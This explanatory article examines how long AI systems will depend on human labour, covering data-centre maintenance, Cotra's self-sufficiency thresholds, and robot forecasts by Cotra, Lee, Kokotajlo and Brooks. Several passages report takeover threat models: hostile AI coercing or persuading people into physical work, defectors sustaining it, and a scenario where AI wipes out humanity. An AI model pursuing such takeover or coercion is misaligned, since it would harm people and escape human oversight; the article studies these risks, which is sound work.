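# Humanoid robots, machines that build machines, and how long AI will need people

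## What AI systems still need people to do

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems run on machines that people have to make, power and repair. When someone types a question to a chatbot, the text travels to a data centre, a building that holds thousands of computers called servers. Chips there, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), run the AI model and send back an answer within seconds. Nobody in the building helps write the answer, but many people there and elsewhere keep the machines working. The AI supply chain includes everything that produces and runs AI systems, from mines and chip factories to power plants and data centres, and it depends on human labour at almost every stage. Forecasters disagree sharply about how long that will last, and much of their disagreement is about robots.

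### The people behind one answer

Hardware in a data centre fails all the time. *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on systems that answer users' requests, cites IBM's experience of hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 per cent a month, with many of the failures needing repair by the vendor. Suppose nobody repaired anything, and failures went on striking the surviving machines at the same pace. The data centre would then lose somewhere between a fifth and almost half of its hardware in a year. (This is a rough upper figure, since a restart clears some faults.)

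Training, the long computation that produces a model, is even more fragile because thousands of GPUs work in step and one fault can halt them all. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training Meta's Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 GPUs, or nearly eight a day. *AIReSim* (Pattabiraman, Patel and Lin, 2026) gives a higher count of 466, which probably includes planned stops, and attributes 78 per cent of the failures to hardware.

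Only some of these failures need a technician. Pattabiraman and colleagues, who work at Meta and the University of British Columbia, write that a failed server usually goes through automated tests and repairs first, and a person looks at it only if those do not help. Manual repair covers more faults than automated repair and fails less often, but it takes far longer. The example settings in their simulator, which they call illustrative, are three days for manual repair and 30 minutes for automated repair. *SIGMA* (2025), a paper on a training system with roughly 1,700 to 2,100 AI chips, reports that software handled most of the detection and recovery, but the time it took to repair a broken machine depended mainly on the schedule of an outside servicing firm. Software already does much of the work of detecting faults and routing around them, but people still remove the broken parts from the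 racks.

The duties in one advertisement, Duke Capital Partners' *Data Center Operations Technician*, give an idea of that work: diagnosing and repairing servers, swapping network equipment, coming on site in emergencies. Other staff look after the building itself. Equinix's *More than servers* (2026), by a company that runs data centres, describes teams who work around the clock on power and cooling as well as on computers. Some of the work is closer to logistics than to repair. IT Brew's *Data centers face shortage of professionals with experience* tells of Kurt Bogle, who oversaw seven data-centre buildings when a transformer failed a test in Thanksgiving week of 2022. He had to find a replacement and arrange the swap with managers on site, all without interrupting service. (He found a spare.)

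Data-centre technicians are hard to hire. Half of the jobs stay advertised for more than a month, according to *US data center firms are struggling to fill technician vacancies* (Hale, 2026). The number of staff per site may nonetheless be falling. Chris McLean, a data-centre consultant, told IEEE Spectrum that six engineers now run a data centre that might once have needed 60. He added that operators increasingly send critical maintenance to outside specialists, so outsourcing accounts for some of the drop.

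Outside the data centre, grid operators match electricity supply to demand minute by minute, and crews maintain the power lines and plants. An AI service needs all of this labour to keep running from week to week.

Over a decade, AI systems need other people too, because chips wear out or fall behind and the companies want more of them. Miners dig high-purity quartz, factories turn it into thin silicon wafers, and chip makers etch circuits into the wafers with lithography machines, which print patterns with light. Construction workers put up the data centers that house the chips. In Financial Express' *Google says data centers creating hundreds of trade jobs*, a Google manager names master electricians, lead pipefitters and project managers among the trades in demand. Business Report's *The AI data center boom is sparking fierce competition for skilled labor* notes that building a data center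 takes far more workers than operating one. If quartz mining stopped, chatbots would keep working at first, and the shortage would come when the machines needed replacing.

### Self-sufficient AI

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, proposes calling AI self-sufficient once it would need none of this human labour. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) considers a set of AI systems together with the physical infrastructure they need: the chips they run on, the industry that makes and powers those chips, and robots that can build and maintain that industry. The set is self-sufficient if the AI systems could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely even if every human suddenly died.

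The definition requires upkeep and growth. In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, where the post first appeared, Cotra compares the upkeep to a living body's fight against entropy. Machines would have to repair, and eventually replace, the power supply, buildings and chips. Better software could allow growth for a while by fitting more copies of a model onto the same hardware. After that, growth would require more quartz, wafers, buildings and power plants.

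Self-sufficiency also depends on what is already in place. Suppose AI systems could run robots in power plants well, but people went on doing that work themselves. If those people then died, the AI systems would have to build and send out the robots before the grid failed, and they might not manage it. On Cotra's definition, such systems are probably not yet self-sufficient, however clever they are. She also expects a period in which robots do most of the work, people still do odd tasks, and it is unclear how replaceable those people are.

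Cotra is interested in AI self-sufficiency because she worries that AI systems with goals opposed to ours might kill everyone. Systems that did so before they were self-sufficient would shut themselves down too. But she grants that AI systems could take control before then and persuade or coerce people into doing key physical jobs for them. It is therefore useful to distinguish full self-sufficiency from weaker conditions, several of which Cotra discusses with Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI and robotics, in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*

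An AI system might have all the necessary knowledge and lack only the ability to do physical work. People wearing cameras and earpieces would then follow its instructions step by step. AI-directed human labour, as this is called, could involve an enormous number of people, but they would not need expertise of their own.

Or AI might need only a few people, whether experts or not. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people sustain today's AI systems. She argues that if the number fell to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could keep a hostile AI running. Lee doubts that thousands would be enough, because the remaining tasks are spread across the world. If a mine in Chile supplies something essential, for example, somebody has to be at that mine.

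Lastly, AI-run machines might operate without people but produce too little to sustain themselves. If a chip industry made 1,000 chips a month without human help while 10,000 burned out, its stock of chips would shrink. To be self-sufficient, the machines would have to produce replacements at least as fast as equipment wears out, and then faster.

### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

Cotra offers three thresholds for measuring how far a whole sector has been automated, in another post in Planned Obsolescence. Each depends on what would happen to output if people stopped doing any of the work. In her example, farming, yields would probably fall by well over 90 per cent without tractors, seed drills, combine harvesters and other modern machines. Yet if no human could do any farm work, the machines would sit idle and there would be no harvest, as there would have been none without people in the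 year 1000.

Adequacy is the point at which machines can first produce anything without people, however slowly or clumsily. Parity is the point at which removing the machines would first reduce output more than removing the people. Supremacy is the point at which removing the people would increase output, because they use resources and get in the way. Chess has already reached supremacy, since a computer alone wins more games per dollar than a computer with a human partner, whose living costs must also be covered.

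This example uses a region that harvests 100 tonnes of grain when people and machines work together. The row for today follows Cotra's estimates, and the other numbers are illustrative.

| Stage | Harvest without people | Harvest without machines |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 0 tonnes | under 10 tonnes |
| Adequacy | 1 tonne | under 10 tonnes |
| Parity | 15 tonnes | under 10 tonnes |
| Supremacy | 110 tonnes | under 10 tonnes |

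The losses in a row need not add up to 100, because people and machines make each other more productive. Parity can therefore be easier to reach than the word suggests. Farming already depends so heavily on machinery that machines working without people would reach parity with little more than a tenth of the normal harvest. Cotra expects people to remain better at many subtasks when a sector first reaches parity. Her definition of "full automation" in AI research is stricter. It requires that a leading company could dismiss all its technical staff and slow its progress by less than a quarter.

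AI may reach adequacy without anyone noticing, because an AI company would not hand over its research as soon as machines could only just do it, in the same way that a farmer would not hand over a farm that early. Cotra thinks AI agents left alone with AI research today would get stuck within weeks, but she admits that this is not entirely obvious.

She applies the thresholds separately to AI research and to AI production, which includes chip factories, their equipment suppliers, power plants and the rest of the supply chain. A program can do a good deal of research without touching anything, but production also needs people or robots to do physical work.

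### Humanoid and specialised robots

Physical autonomy is the ability of AI-run machines to do physical work without human hands or supervision. Some of these machines are specialised robots, each built for one kind of task, such as a welding arm or a driverless truck. Data centres have begun to use them. Data Center Frontier's *How Robotics Is Re-Engineering Data Center Construction and Operations* describes a floor-drilling robot that, according to its makers, drilled more than 90,000 holes in a pilot and worked up to ten times as fast as older methods. Fortune (2026) reports that four-legged robots now patrol data centres. A humanoid robot is roughly human-sized, has arms and hands, and moves on legs or sometimes wheels. Its makers intend it to work in places built for people.

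A human shape is seldom the best choice for any one task. Lee notes that a simpler machine can often do 90 per cent of a job more cheaply and break down less, provided that somebody brings it the box of parts. Humanoids are appealing because they could do these leftover tasks. Stairs, doors, ladders, valves and hand tools all suit human bodies, so a machine with similar reach and grip could in principle take over one such task after another without anyone rebuilding the workplace. Another option is to change the workplace. Lee suggests that if machines had bigger knobs, cheap, reliable robots with poor hands might still do most jobs.

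Much of the difficulty lies in manipulation, which means grasping, moving and using objects, as distinct from walking or balancing. Replacing a cable is one example. Microsoft Research's *Future AI Infrastructure* describes robots that handle and clean optical cables in crowded server racks, where the cables bend when touched and hide one another from the camera. How finely a robot can do such things depends partly on its degrees of freedom, which are the independent ways its joints can move. A hinge like the elbow has one, a shoulder has three because it can swing forwards, swing sideways and twist, and the human hand has a great many in a small space.

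A robot also needs something to decide its movements. In teleoperation, a person controls them from a distance. A robot policy is a learned program that turns what the robot senses into its next movement. If a robot folds a shirt while a person steers it, its body is good enough for folding shirts, but the demonstration doesn't show whether it could do so alone. Cotra and Lee both think humanoids are not yet very useful. Cotra suspects that their "brains" limit them more than their bodies do, while Lee puts more weight on hands, durability and repair.

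### Two kinds of dependence

AI's need for human labour is separate from people's reliance on AI, and the two can move in opposite directions. A hospital that hands its scheduling to an AI system relies on AI more than before, but the system still needs just as many electricians. AI companies are also becoming more reliant on AI. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all plan, in their public statements on safety, to use AI increasingly for the work of keeping AI safe. In the extreme case, where AI production has reached supremacy, she pictures countries that depend wholly on automated armies, while the AI systems need nothing from the people they defend.

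Forecasts of how quickly AI's need for human labour will shrink fall into roughly three groups. Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not be able to sustain itself within ten years. Lee and others expect physical autonomy to take decades. A third group thinks AI could act in the world without capable robots, for instance by directing people or by using technologies that do not yet exist.

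## The view that AI could sustain itself within about ten years

In Planned Obsolescence on 5 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and more likely than not will exist within ten. Her ten-year forecast means that if a plague killed every human in the first quarter of 2036, the remaining AI systems could probably survive and keep growing for centuries. She expects that even many people who believe artificial general intelligence is already here would call this crazy.

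### Cotra's argument

Cotra doesn't set out her reasons as a list, but her posts and her discussion with Timothy B. Lee contain an argument with five premises:

1. AI systems will take over AI research before they take over physical work.
2. The systems that result will learn new skills, including physical ones, from far less data than today's systems need.
3. Poor control holds humanoid robots back more than poor hardware does.
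4. AI companies and chip makers have strong reasons to automate their own production, and little will stop them for long.
5. Once the skills exist, manufacturers can put enough robots and other machines to work within a few years.

It follows that AI systems will probably be able to sustain themselves by early 2036.

The timetable begins with AI research, for which Cotra gives rough dates for adequacy, parity and supremacy in a later post in Planned Obsolescence. She expects AI systems to become barely able to do AI research without people in the next couple of years, and she wouldn't be totally shocked to learn that they already can. Parity, when losing the AI systems would slow research more than losing the people, could come a couple of years after that. Millions of AI researchers would then be working in place of today's thousands of human ones, so she puts supremacy only a year later.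 Counting from 2026, these dates come to about 2028, 2030 and 2031.

AI production would follow. Cotra thinks that crossing the same thresholds there would mainly be a matter of rolling AI out to enough places and making enough actuators, the motors and other parts that move a machine. If AI reaches research supremacy in 2031 and self-sufficiency by early 2036, the roll-out has about five years. (That figure comes from putting her two posts side by side. She doesn't state it herself.)

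Cotra argues that automating AI research, which happens on computers, would also help robots do physical work such as repairing a pump. Automated researchers would produce systems that need orders of magnitude less data to learn a skill, so a job that takes 10,000 demonstrations to teach today might then take 100. In her discussion with Lee, she says such a system would approach an unfamiliar task by combing through the textbooks, doing the job badly at first and improving by trial and error. She also expects companies to train AI systems directly on the physical tasks that slow chip production, because that would be profitable. Her forecast assumes progress on both data efficiency and this direct training.

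Her argument that control is the main obstacle relies largely on comparisons. She thinks driverless cars were also held back more by software than by hardware. She expects physical work to follow the same course as intellectual work. Programmers first automated arithmetic and chess with methods specific to each, and later, models trained on very broad material learned coding, conversation and essay writing at around the same time. A factory robot is like the chess program, while a driverless car copes with many situations but can only drive. General-purpose robots would come next, so she considers the companies now training robots by imitation and by trial and error important. If she is right, some of the humanoids already being built in their thousands could become useful as soon as better software arrived. The history of driverless cars gives less reason for optimism about timing. By Lee's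 account, Waymo's software handled 99 per cent of cases about ten years ago, but progress on the last fraction of a per cent proved very hard to forecast.

Cotra also sees a profit motive for automating chip factories. AI companies are already straining the capacity of TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes their most advanced chips, and she doesn't think it is expanding fast enough for the demand she expects in a year or two. Lee asked whether a chip factory would run dramatically faster without its workers and, if not, why automating it would be hugely profitable. Cotra replied that the main gain would come from having more factories. Clara Collier, who moderated the discussion, added that American attempts to build chip factories run short of trained people. Lee accepts that more factories would be profitable, but he suspects that the scarce resource is expertise that is hard to write down.

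Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster, expects the price of computing to rise steeply at first. He thinks robots will eventually take over much of the supply chain and bring the price down towards the cost of raw inputs and tools. According to a summary of his argument by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, prices would fall only once AI had already begun to transform the economy. High prices give companies a reason to automate chip production, but companies would still need the robots to do it.

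The incentive to train robots also varies between companies. A chip maker has good reason to train a robot for a job in its own factory, but a small supplier of valves or solvents may have little. When Collier raised the many thousands of components further up the supply chain, Cotra guessed that general-purpose robots would make them. Her premise about incentives therefore depends on her premise about learning, because robots will spread to small and obscure jobs only if teaching them is cheap.

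### Why she expects a short delay

Once AI systems have the necessary abilities, Cotra expects AI companies and their suppliers to be using them widely within a couple of years. She doubts that laws, reluctant staff or physical limits could hold them up for longer. She argues in Planned Obsolescence that the industry is neither highly regulated nor consumer-facing, and that its culture is open to new technology. AI companies are already trying hard to automate their own research, and she guesses that chip designers are doing the same. If a supplier moves too slowly, an AI company can try to take over that stage of production itself. She also expects earlier AI systems to have automated much of the supply chain by the time AI gains the last of these abilities, so companies would only be upgrading workflows that already run on AI.

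She calls this an open research problem, and her reasons apply more to AI companies and chip designers than to the rest of the chain. Mines, power stations and electricity grids operate under permits and safety rules. An AI company could buy a power station and still need permission to run it without staff.

Adoption also takes time where no law restricts it. AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* distinguishes improvements in AI models from the products built on them, early use, and the longer process of organisations changing how they work. In software engineering, models became really useful only after developers built them into coding agents, and early users tried loose "vibe coding" before finding more disciplined methods. Programmers can test a new method in an afternoon, but the operators of a mine or a chip factory need longer, and their mistakes cost more.

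The physical limits are easier to quantify. According to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*, companies in China can build a new factory in as little as six to nine months, though they usually take ten to twelve, while most Western countries need more than two years. The supply of high-precision reducers, gearboxes that turn a motor's fast spin into slow, strong movement at a joint, currently limits humanoid production to roughly 500,000 a year, about 30 times present output. Cotra thinks an AI civilisation of reasonable size would need millions of bodies. At 500,000 a year, each million would take two years, not counting replacements for robots that wear out. A delay of only a couple of years is therefore plausible if manufacturers expand well before the AI abilities arrive, or if specialised machines do much of the work, but unlikely if expansion starts late.

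Cotra also names developments that would lengthen her forecast. Google DeepMind has shown robots coping with slight disturbances in their surroundings, and she expects that technology to improve meaningfully within a couple of years. If it stagnated completely, she would push back her date for the robot route. She would also conclude that progress was slower if humanoids or specialised machines didn't take over more of the AI supply chain. She is less sure about robot hands, and wants to know whether anyone could build a great one for $100 million. If so, the remaining problem would be cost, which tends to fall as production grows. If nobody could build one at any price, engineers would still have something to discover, and it is much harder to predict when that would happen.

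### The robot economy in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, describes a faster route to the same result. The AI Futures Project is a non-profit forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, who previously worked at OpenAI. In the scenario, AI progresses from fully automating coding to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at intellectual work, over the course of 2027 (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*).

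Kokotajlo expects superintelligent systems, once they exist, to be held back by their inability to act directly on the physical world, and so to pour resources into robotics and create a robot economy within months. He compares this to wartime, when manufacturers switched to making weapons. Car factories already handle components similar to those in robots, and their owners could switch them to making robots in much the same way. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* describes one version of the story in which AI wipes out humanity at the start of the next decade to make room for its own infrastructure. This ending implies that AI could sustain itself without people only about five years after the scenario appeared.

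Cotra expects companies to automate factories and research in parallel, which would give AI a large stock of machines to start from. Kokotajlo's account depends more on superhuman engineers who compress years of design and construction into months. His robot makers would start with existing car plants, which matters because even the fastest new factories in Epoch AI's figures take six months to build. But converting an assembly line doesn't by itself produce more precision reducers. Superintelligent designers might find a joint that works without them, but nobody can test that yet.

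In 2026 Kokotajlo still expected robots to matter, warning that robot armies under superintelligent command would eventually hold the real hard power. However, the dates in his group's recent forecasts are for intellectual work. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Their biggest piece of evidence was an estimate by METR, Cotra's employer, that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration was due to AI.

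Forecasts of when AI will automate white-collar work or take over are separate from forecasts about robots. Paul Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, sees a high risk of takeover within three years, meaning that AI systems would be in charge of Earth as humans are now. Such systems could still depend on people to repair their power stations.

### Where the argument could fail

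Cotra's robot route can work on schedule only if all five premises hold by 2036. If each had an 87 per cent chance of holding, given the ones before it, the chance of all five holding would be 50 per cent. At 80 per cent each, it would be 33 per cent. But her forecast doesn't depend entirely on robots. She thinks AI far more intelligent than people might invent tiny self-copying machines instead, and she finds it hard to give that a very low probability. The more likely it is, the less her forecast depends on the robot route.

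Research automation has the most evidence behind it. The AI Futures group says AI reaches its "superhuman researcher" milestone when a company would rather keep its AI researchers and no humans than the world's best human researchers and no AI. That is close to Cotra's research parity, which she put at about 2030. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the chance of reaching it in 2027 is not far below half. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), which uses deliberately conservative assumptions, gives a later median estimate of late 2032 for automating more than 99 per cent of AI research and development.

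If Cotra's intervals between research and self-sufficiency stayed the same, parity in 2027 would bring self-sufficiency forward to about 2033, while METR's date would put it in late 2037. The disagreement about research therefore shifts her date by only four or five years. Research could also speed up less than anyone in this group expects. Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, writes in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* that nobody knows whether progress would fizzle out or shoot upwards once AI talent far outstrips the computing power available for experiments. If it fizzled out, companies would still go on training robots, and self-sufficiency would come later, through ordinary progress.

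The step from automated research to quick physical learning is less certain. The acceleration in 2026 came from work on software, where experiments run on a computer, whereas a robot has to practise in real time and can break things. Cotra herself lists learning on the job and flexible long-term memory among the core abilities in which AI agents still lag behind people. A great many automated researchers could work on these problems, but their success in software doesn't guarantee that they would solve them.

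A made-up example illustrates how much depends on this step. Suppose the AI supply chain involves 5,000 kinds of physical task, and from the start of 2026 robot makers teach robots 250 of them a year by collecting demonstrations for one task after another. By 2031, when AI reaches research supremacy, robots can do 1,250 of them. If automated researchers then cut the data needed by a factor of ten, robots learn the other 3,750 in a year and a half. With three more years for roll-out, AI becomes self-sufficient in 2035. If AI still reaches research supremacy in 2031 but the need for data stays the same, robots take 15 years to learn those 3,750 tasks, and with the same roll-out time AI becomes self-sufficient in 2049.

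Progress may be faster than in the slow case, because robots already at work would collect data and many tasks resemble one another. It may also be slower, because robot makers would probably leave the rarest and hardest tasks until last. Either way, for a long period AI would do the research and design, robots would do the common physical jobs, and people would do the rest. In *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, a scenario with a slower start than *AI 2027*, household robots take until 2028–2030 to reach the stage of reliability and adoption that Waymo's driverless taxis had reached in 2025.

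Hardware could fall short even if AI learns quickly. An AI that had learned every job in a power station still couldn't keep it running if its robots' fingers couldn't feel a loose thread on a bolt or their elbow motors wore out in a week. AI engineers could design better parts, but someone would have to make them, and proving that a motor lasts for years takes long testing even when engineers speed up the wear.

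People might also decide not to hand over the work, in which case even very capable AI wouldn't be self-sufficient. Employers might keep human workers because they cost less, and governments might restrict the most capable systems. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, now wants governments to do so. Its *AI 2040*, presented as a recommendation and not a prediction, describes the United States and China acting to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

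## The view that physical autonomy is decades away

Rodney Brooks and Timothy B. Lee both think robots are decades away from taking over people's physical work, but for different reasons. Brooks, a roboticist, argues that skilled hands depend on touch and that humanoid makers are training their robots with almost no touch data. Lee points to delivery robots and driverless cars, which worked long before they became common. The two arguments are independent, so even if engineers solved touch tomorrow, Lee would still expect manufacturers to need 10 to 20 years to put enough robots to work.

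Brooks is also more sceptical than Lee about AI itself. In their debate, Cotra recalled Lee saying he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the cognitive abilities for self-sufficiency within ten years, but he doubts that it would have enough bodies. According to the Deccan Herald profile *Robotics pioneer says the field has lost its way*, Brooks plans a book on why people won't create intelligence artificially for another 300 years. His argument about touch doesn't depend on this much bolder claim.

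### Brooks on touch

Brooks led MIT's AI laboratory and co-founded iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner. He later founded Rethink Robotics, which sold thousands of robots with arms and a torso but no legs. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, published in September 2025, he called it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect humanoids to do manual work as well as people, and more cheaply, within decades. He has a commercial interest, because his present company makes wheeled warehouse robots and investors have asked him why it bothers when humanoids will supposedly take most jobs in two years.

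He is attacking the specific promise that a humanoid will step into an existing job without anyone changing how the work is done. To do that, it would need hands about as good as a person's. Engineers have been working on robot hands since at least 1961, when Heinrich Ernst at MIT had a computer-controlled arm stacking blocks. Most industrial robots still grip with two parallel fingers or suction cups.

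Companies now hope their robots can learn skills that engineers couldn't design. Figure, an American maker of humanoids, plans to teach its robots new skills from first-person videos. Tesla's workers wear helmets and backpacks with five cameras while they fold T-shirts and pick things up. In other projects, a person controls the robot remotely and software learns to copy the movements, but the operator feels little or nothing of what the robot touches.

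The companies have a good precedent, because learning from huge amounts of data transformed speech recognition, image labelling and text generation. Brooks thinks they have misread it. In all three cases, he argues, engineers first put the data into a form based on how people hear, see or write:

- Speech systems cut sound into frames of about 25 milliseconds and split it into frequency bands. The methods grew out of telephone engineering, which had established how much of a voice signal a listener needs.
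- Image systems keep neighbouring pixels together and use a network design that Kunihiko Fukushima modelled on the visual cortex of cats and monkeys.
- Language models start from writing, which people invented to store and send language. Software then breaks English text into roughly 50,000 words and word fragments.

People can record a voice and play it back years later, but nobody can do the same with touch, such as the feel of a screw catching its thread.

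Brooks then argues that touch matters a great deal. A human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light touch in its hairless skin, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. Some detect the tiny vibrations an object makes as it starts to slip. Muscles and tendons also sense stretch and force. A video can record where the fingers are, but not how hard they press.

His most vivid evidence is a pair of videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, her fingertips are anaesthetised, though she can still feel the rest of her hand. She fails several times to pick up a match, fumbles with the one she finally gets, and takes about four times as long.

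A researcher who signed himself Oliver drew a different lesson in the comments under the essay. The woman had relied on touch all her life, yet she managed without it in about 20 extra seconds, and he expected practice to close the gap. His own group has built soft robot hands that handle objects robustly without sensors, because the material gives way in the right places. He still agreed with Brooks about humanoids. The videos are therefore only weak evidence that a machine needs touch, though they are good evidence that people normally use it.

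Brooks also thinks the companies are teaching robots the wrong thing. A robot policy reacts to sensor readings at each moment, whereas a person looking for keys at the bottom of a bag seems to follow a plan and adjust it by touch. If so, a robot would have to learn how to form such plans and how touch should change them. This half of his case is less developed and rests partly on personal experience, but he wrote in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) that he was confident of both halves for the next ten years. He was less sure of his further suggestion that learning may be the wrong approach altogether.

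### Whether something else could replace touch

Another reader reminded Brooks that sceptics once said machines could never master language from text alone, without experience of the things words refer to. Language models proved them wrong, and Brooks admits that the results surprised him too. By the same reasoning, enough video might teach robots to use their hands. But language models produce the same kind of data they learn from, while a robot trained on video would have to produce forces, which video doesn't record. Software can guess some of those forces from the way objects bend, and a robot can learn more by practising, but neither is equivalent to having the forces in the training data.

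Other sensors are a more promising answer. In the discussion between Cotra and Lee, the moderator, Clara Collier, relayed an argument based on driverless cars. Their cameras can't do everything a human eye does, so engineers add radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. A robot hand might similarly combine a simple pressure sensor with infrared and other signals. When a reader suggested much the same to Brooks, he replied that he was arguing only against relying on ordinary colour cameras, as Figure and Tesla said they would.

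This reply narrows his argument considerably, because companies chose to train on video and can switch to other data. Researchers already talk of adding touch sensors or using the data that a robot's joints record during teleoperation, though Deccan Herald notes that nobody knows whether this would be cheap enough. At MIT, Pulkit Agrawal's group fixes a robot hand about ten centimetres from a person's own. The robot hand follows the person's fingers and records what it touches, while the person feels some of the force at the joints. Brooks calls this a step beyond video, but still far from capturing everything a human hand senses.

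Cotra's forecast raises the question of whether faster learning can make up for missing information. Even a system that needs a hundredth of today's data can't learn a grip from recordings that leave out its force. It could learn from its own practice if it had adequate sensors, and automated researchers might design better sensors. Brooks's argument therefore counts most against Cotra's view that poor control holds robots back more than poor hardware, and less against the idea that AI could eventually fix both.

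Some people in the industry don't think robots need human-level hands. Pras Velagapudi, chief technology officer of Agility Robotics, told the profile's author that general-purpose robots can be valuable without them. That may well be true for a business. But a self-sufficient AI population would need more dexterous robots unless machines first made the awkward jobs easier, because those jobs have to be done too.

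### The danger of a falling robot

Brooks's second objection to humanoids is that large ones are unsafe to stand near when they walk. People's bodies are springy, and their tendons store energy from one step to the next. Today's humanoids are stiff and rely on powerful electric motors to stay upright. When a robot starts to tip, its motors pump energy into its legs. The legs pass that energy to the ground within a few hundred milliseconds if the robot recovers, but if it falls, the legs are still moving fast and can badly injure anyone in the way.

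Brooks warns that the danger from a humanoid robot grows much faster than its height, even though small ones seem harmless. Multiplying every length in a robot by *s* multiplies its volume, and therefore its mass, by *s*³. He assumes the energy needed for balance grows in the same proportion, so a robot 50 per cent taller needs 1.5³, or about 3.4, times as much, and one twice as tall needs eight times as much. Leg strength depends on cross-section, which grows only by *s*². The bigger robot therefore needs proportionally thicker legs, which add mass and raise the energy needed by the robot twice as tall to more than eight times the original.

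Brooks uses the formula *F* = *ma* to conclude that energy grows with the cube of a robot's height, but that formula gives force. Kinetic energy is ½*mv*², so it grows with the cube of height if the larger robot's limbs move at the same speed. If they have the same acceleration over proportionally longer distances, they also reach higher speeds, and doubling the height multiplies the energy by 16, so his eightfold figure is, if anything, low.

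Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-size walking robot. Cutting the power during a fall doesn't make the robot safe, because its limbs keep the energy they already have and the heavy machine still falls. The red stop button that industrial robots must have could therefore make a balancing robot more dangerous. Many manufacturers are introducing lighter robots, which Brooks takes as a sign that they agree with him, but these can't carry much or support an elderly person.

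Someone writing for Agility Robotics, which makes the humanoid Digit, replied under the essay that factories can keep people and robots apart, as they already do with other industrial robots. The company has a 24-month plan for a robot that could safely leave its enclosure, and the writer called that timetable conservative. Brooks advised against expecting such a robot soon.

Safety is a serious obstacle in homes and shared workplaces. It matters less for full self-sufficiency, because nobody can be injured in a factory with no people, although a falling robot can still wreck itself and whatever it lands on. Safety would matter most earlier, while people and robots have to work side by side. If safety rules keep humanoids behind barriers, they will get less practice at the varied jobs that people still do.

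### "Humanoids" in fifteen years

Brooks expects there to be plenty of robots called humanoids by about 2040. They will have wheels instead of feet, two at first and perhaps more later. Some will have one arm and others two or three. A few arms will end in five-fingered hands, but many will have two-fingered grippers or suction cups. The robots may have cameras in their hands, sensors that detect light humans can't see, and another pair of eyes low on the body to watch the ground. Many will specialise in one kind of job. Brooks also expects that today's models will be gone and that investors will have lost a lot of money.

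He bases this on how the meanings of other terms have drifted. "Flying car" once meant a vehicle that could both drive and fly, but now usually means an electric helicopter that can't drive.

Brooks's forecast allows for more physical autonomy than its tone suggests. It is consistent with a mine or chip factory run entirely by wheeled machines with three arms. His dates for hands are also closer than "decades" implies. In January he predicted that the dexterity of robots in use would remain "pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036", though he said it might improve markedly. *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026) still listed dexterous robot hands as generally available no earlier than 2030 and, he hopes, by 2040. The two predictions are compatible only if a hand can count as dexterous while being much less capable than a human one.

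### Lee on machines that already work

Counting from 2026, Lee gives self-sufficient AI a less than 10 per cent chance of arriving within 20 years (by 2046). His median is 50 years (2076), and he puts the chance that it never arrives at 10 or 20 per cent. He finds it hard to put numbers on this and describes his view as a strong intuition from years of writing about robots.

One source of the intuition is the slow spread of Starship's lunch-delivery robots, which are boxes on wheels that travel along pavements at four miles an hour. About six years before the discussion, Lee visited George Mason University to see them. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. Starship has since grown a great deal, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee can't say exactly why, but he doesn't think the hardware needed a breakthrough. He suspects that the company had to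 make the robots more reliable and easier to repair, that people still had to maintain them, and that margins were thin.

Brooks's count of the people involved in food robot deliveries fits this explanation. In July he wrote that each delivery takes at least three people: one to load the food, the customer to take it out, and a remote operator to stand by in case of trouble.

Lee's other example is driverless cars. Waymo's technology works, but Lee expects it to be years before most taxis are driverless, because Waymo has to build cars and win regulators' approval. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks (2026) recalls first hearing a talk about a car driving itself on a motorway near Munich in 1987, and riding in a forerunner of Waymo's cars in 2012. By August 2026 Waymo had a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, still a tiny share of the cars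 there.

The cars also need human help. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars got through more than 7,000 dark traffic signals, but some sent requests for a person to confirm what to do. The requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and stationary cars blocked junctions. Waymo also pays gig workers about $20 a time for small jobs such as shutting a door a passenger left open.

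A slow start doesn't rule out fast growth later. Waymo served five major American cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026. If it kept doubling each year, it would pass 50 in 2029. Lee accepts that once manufacturing is properly under way, costs fall fairly predictably each time production doubles, but he worries that robots may be too fragile to reach that stage.

A humanoid prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days, while a human body can work for decades. If a million robots each broke down once a week, they would need about 143,000 repairs a day. Simpler machines already last much longer. Brooks mentions a Sawyer, one of Rethink's legless robots, that had run for 35,236 hours, or about four years of nonstop use, when its factory in Oregon retired it in 2025.

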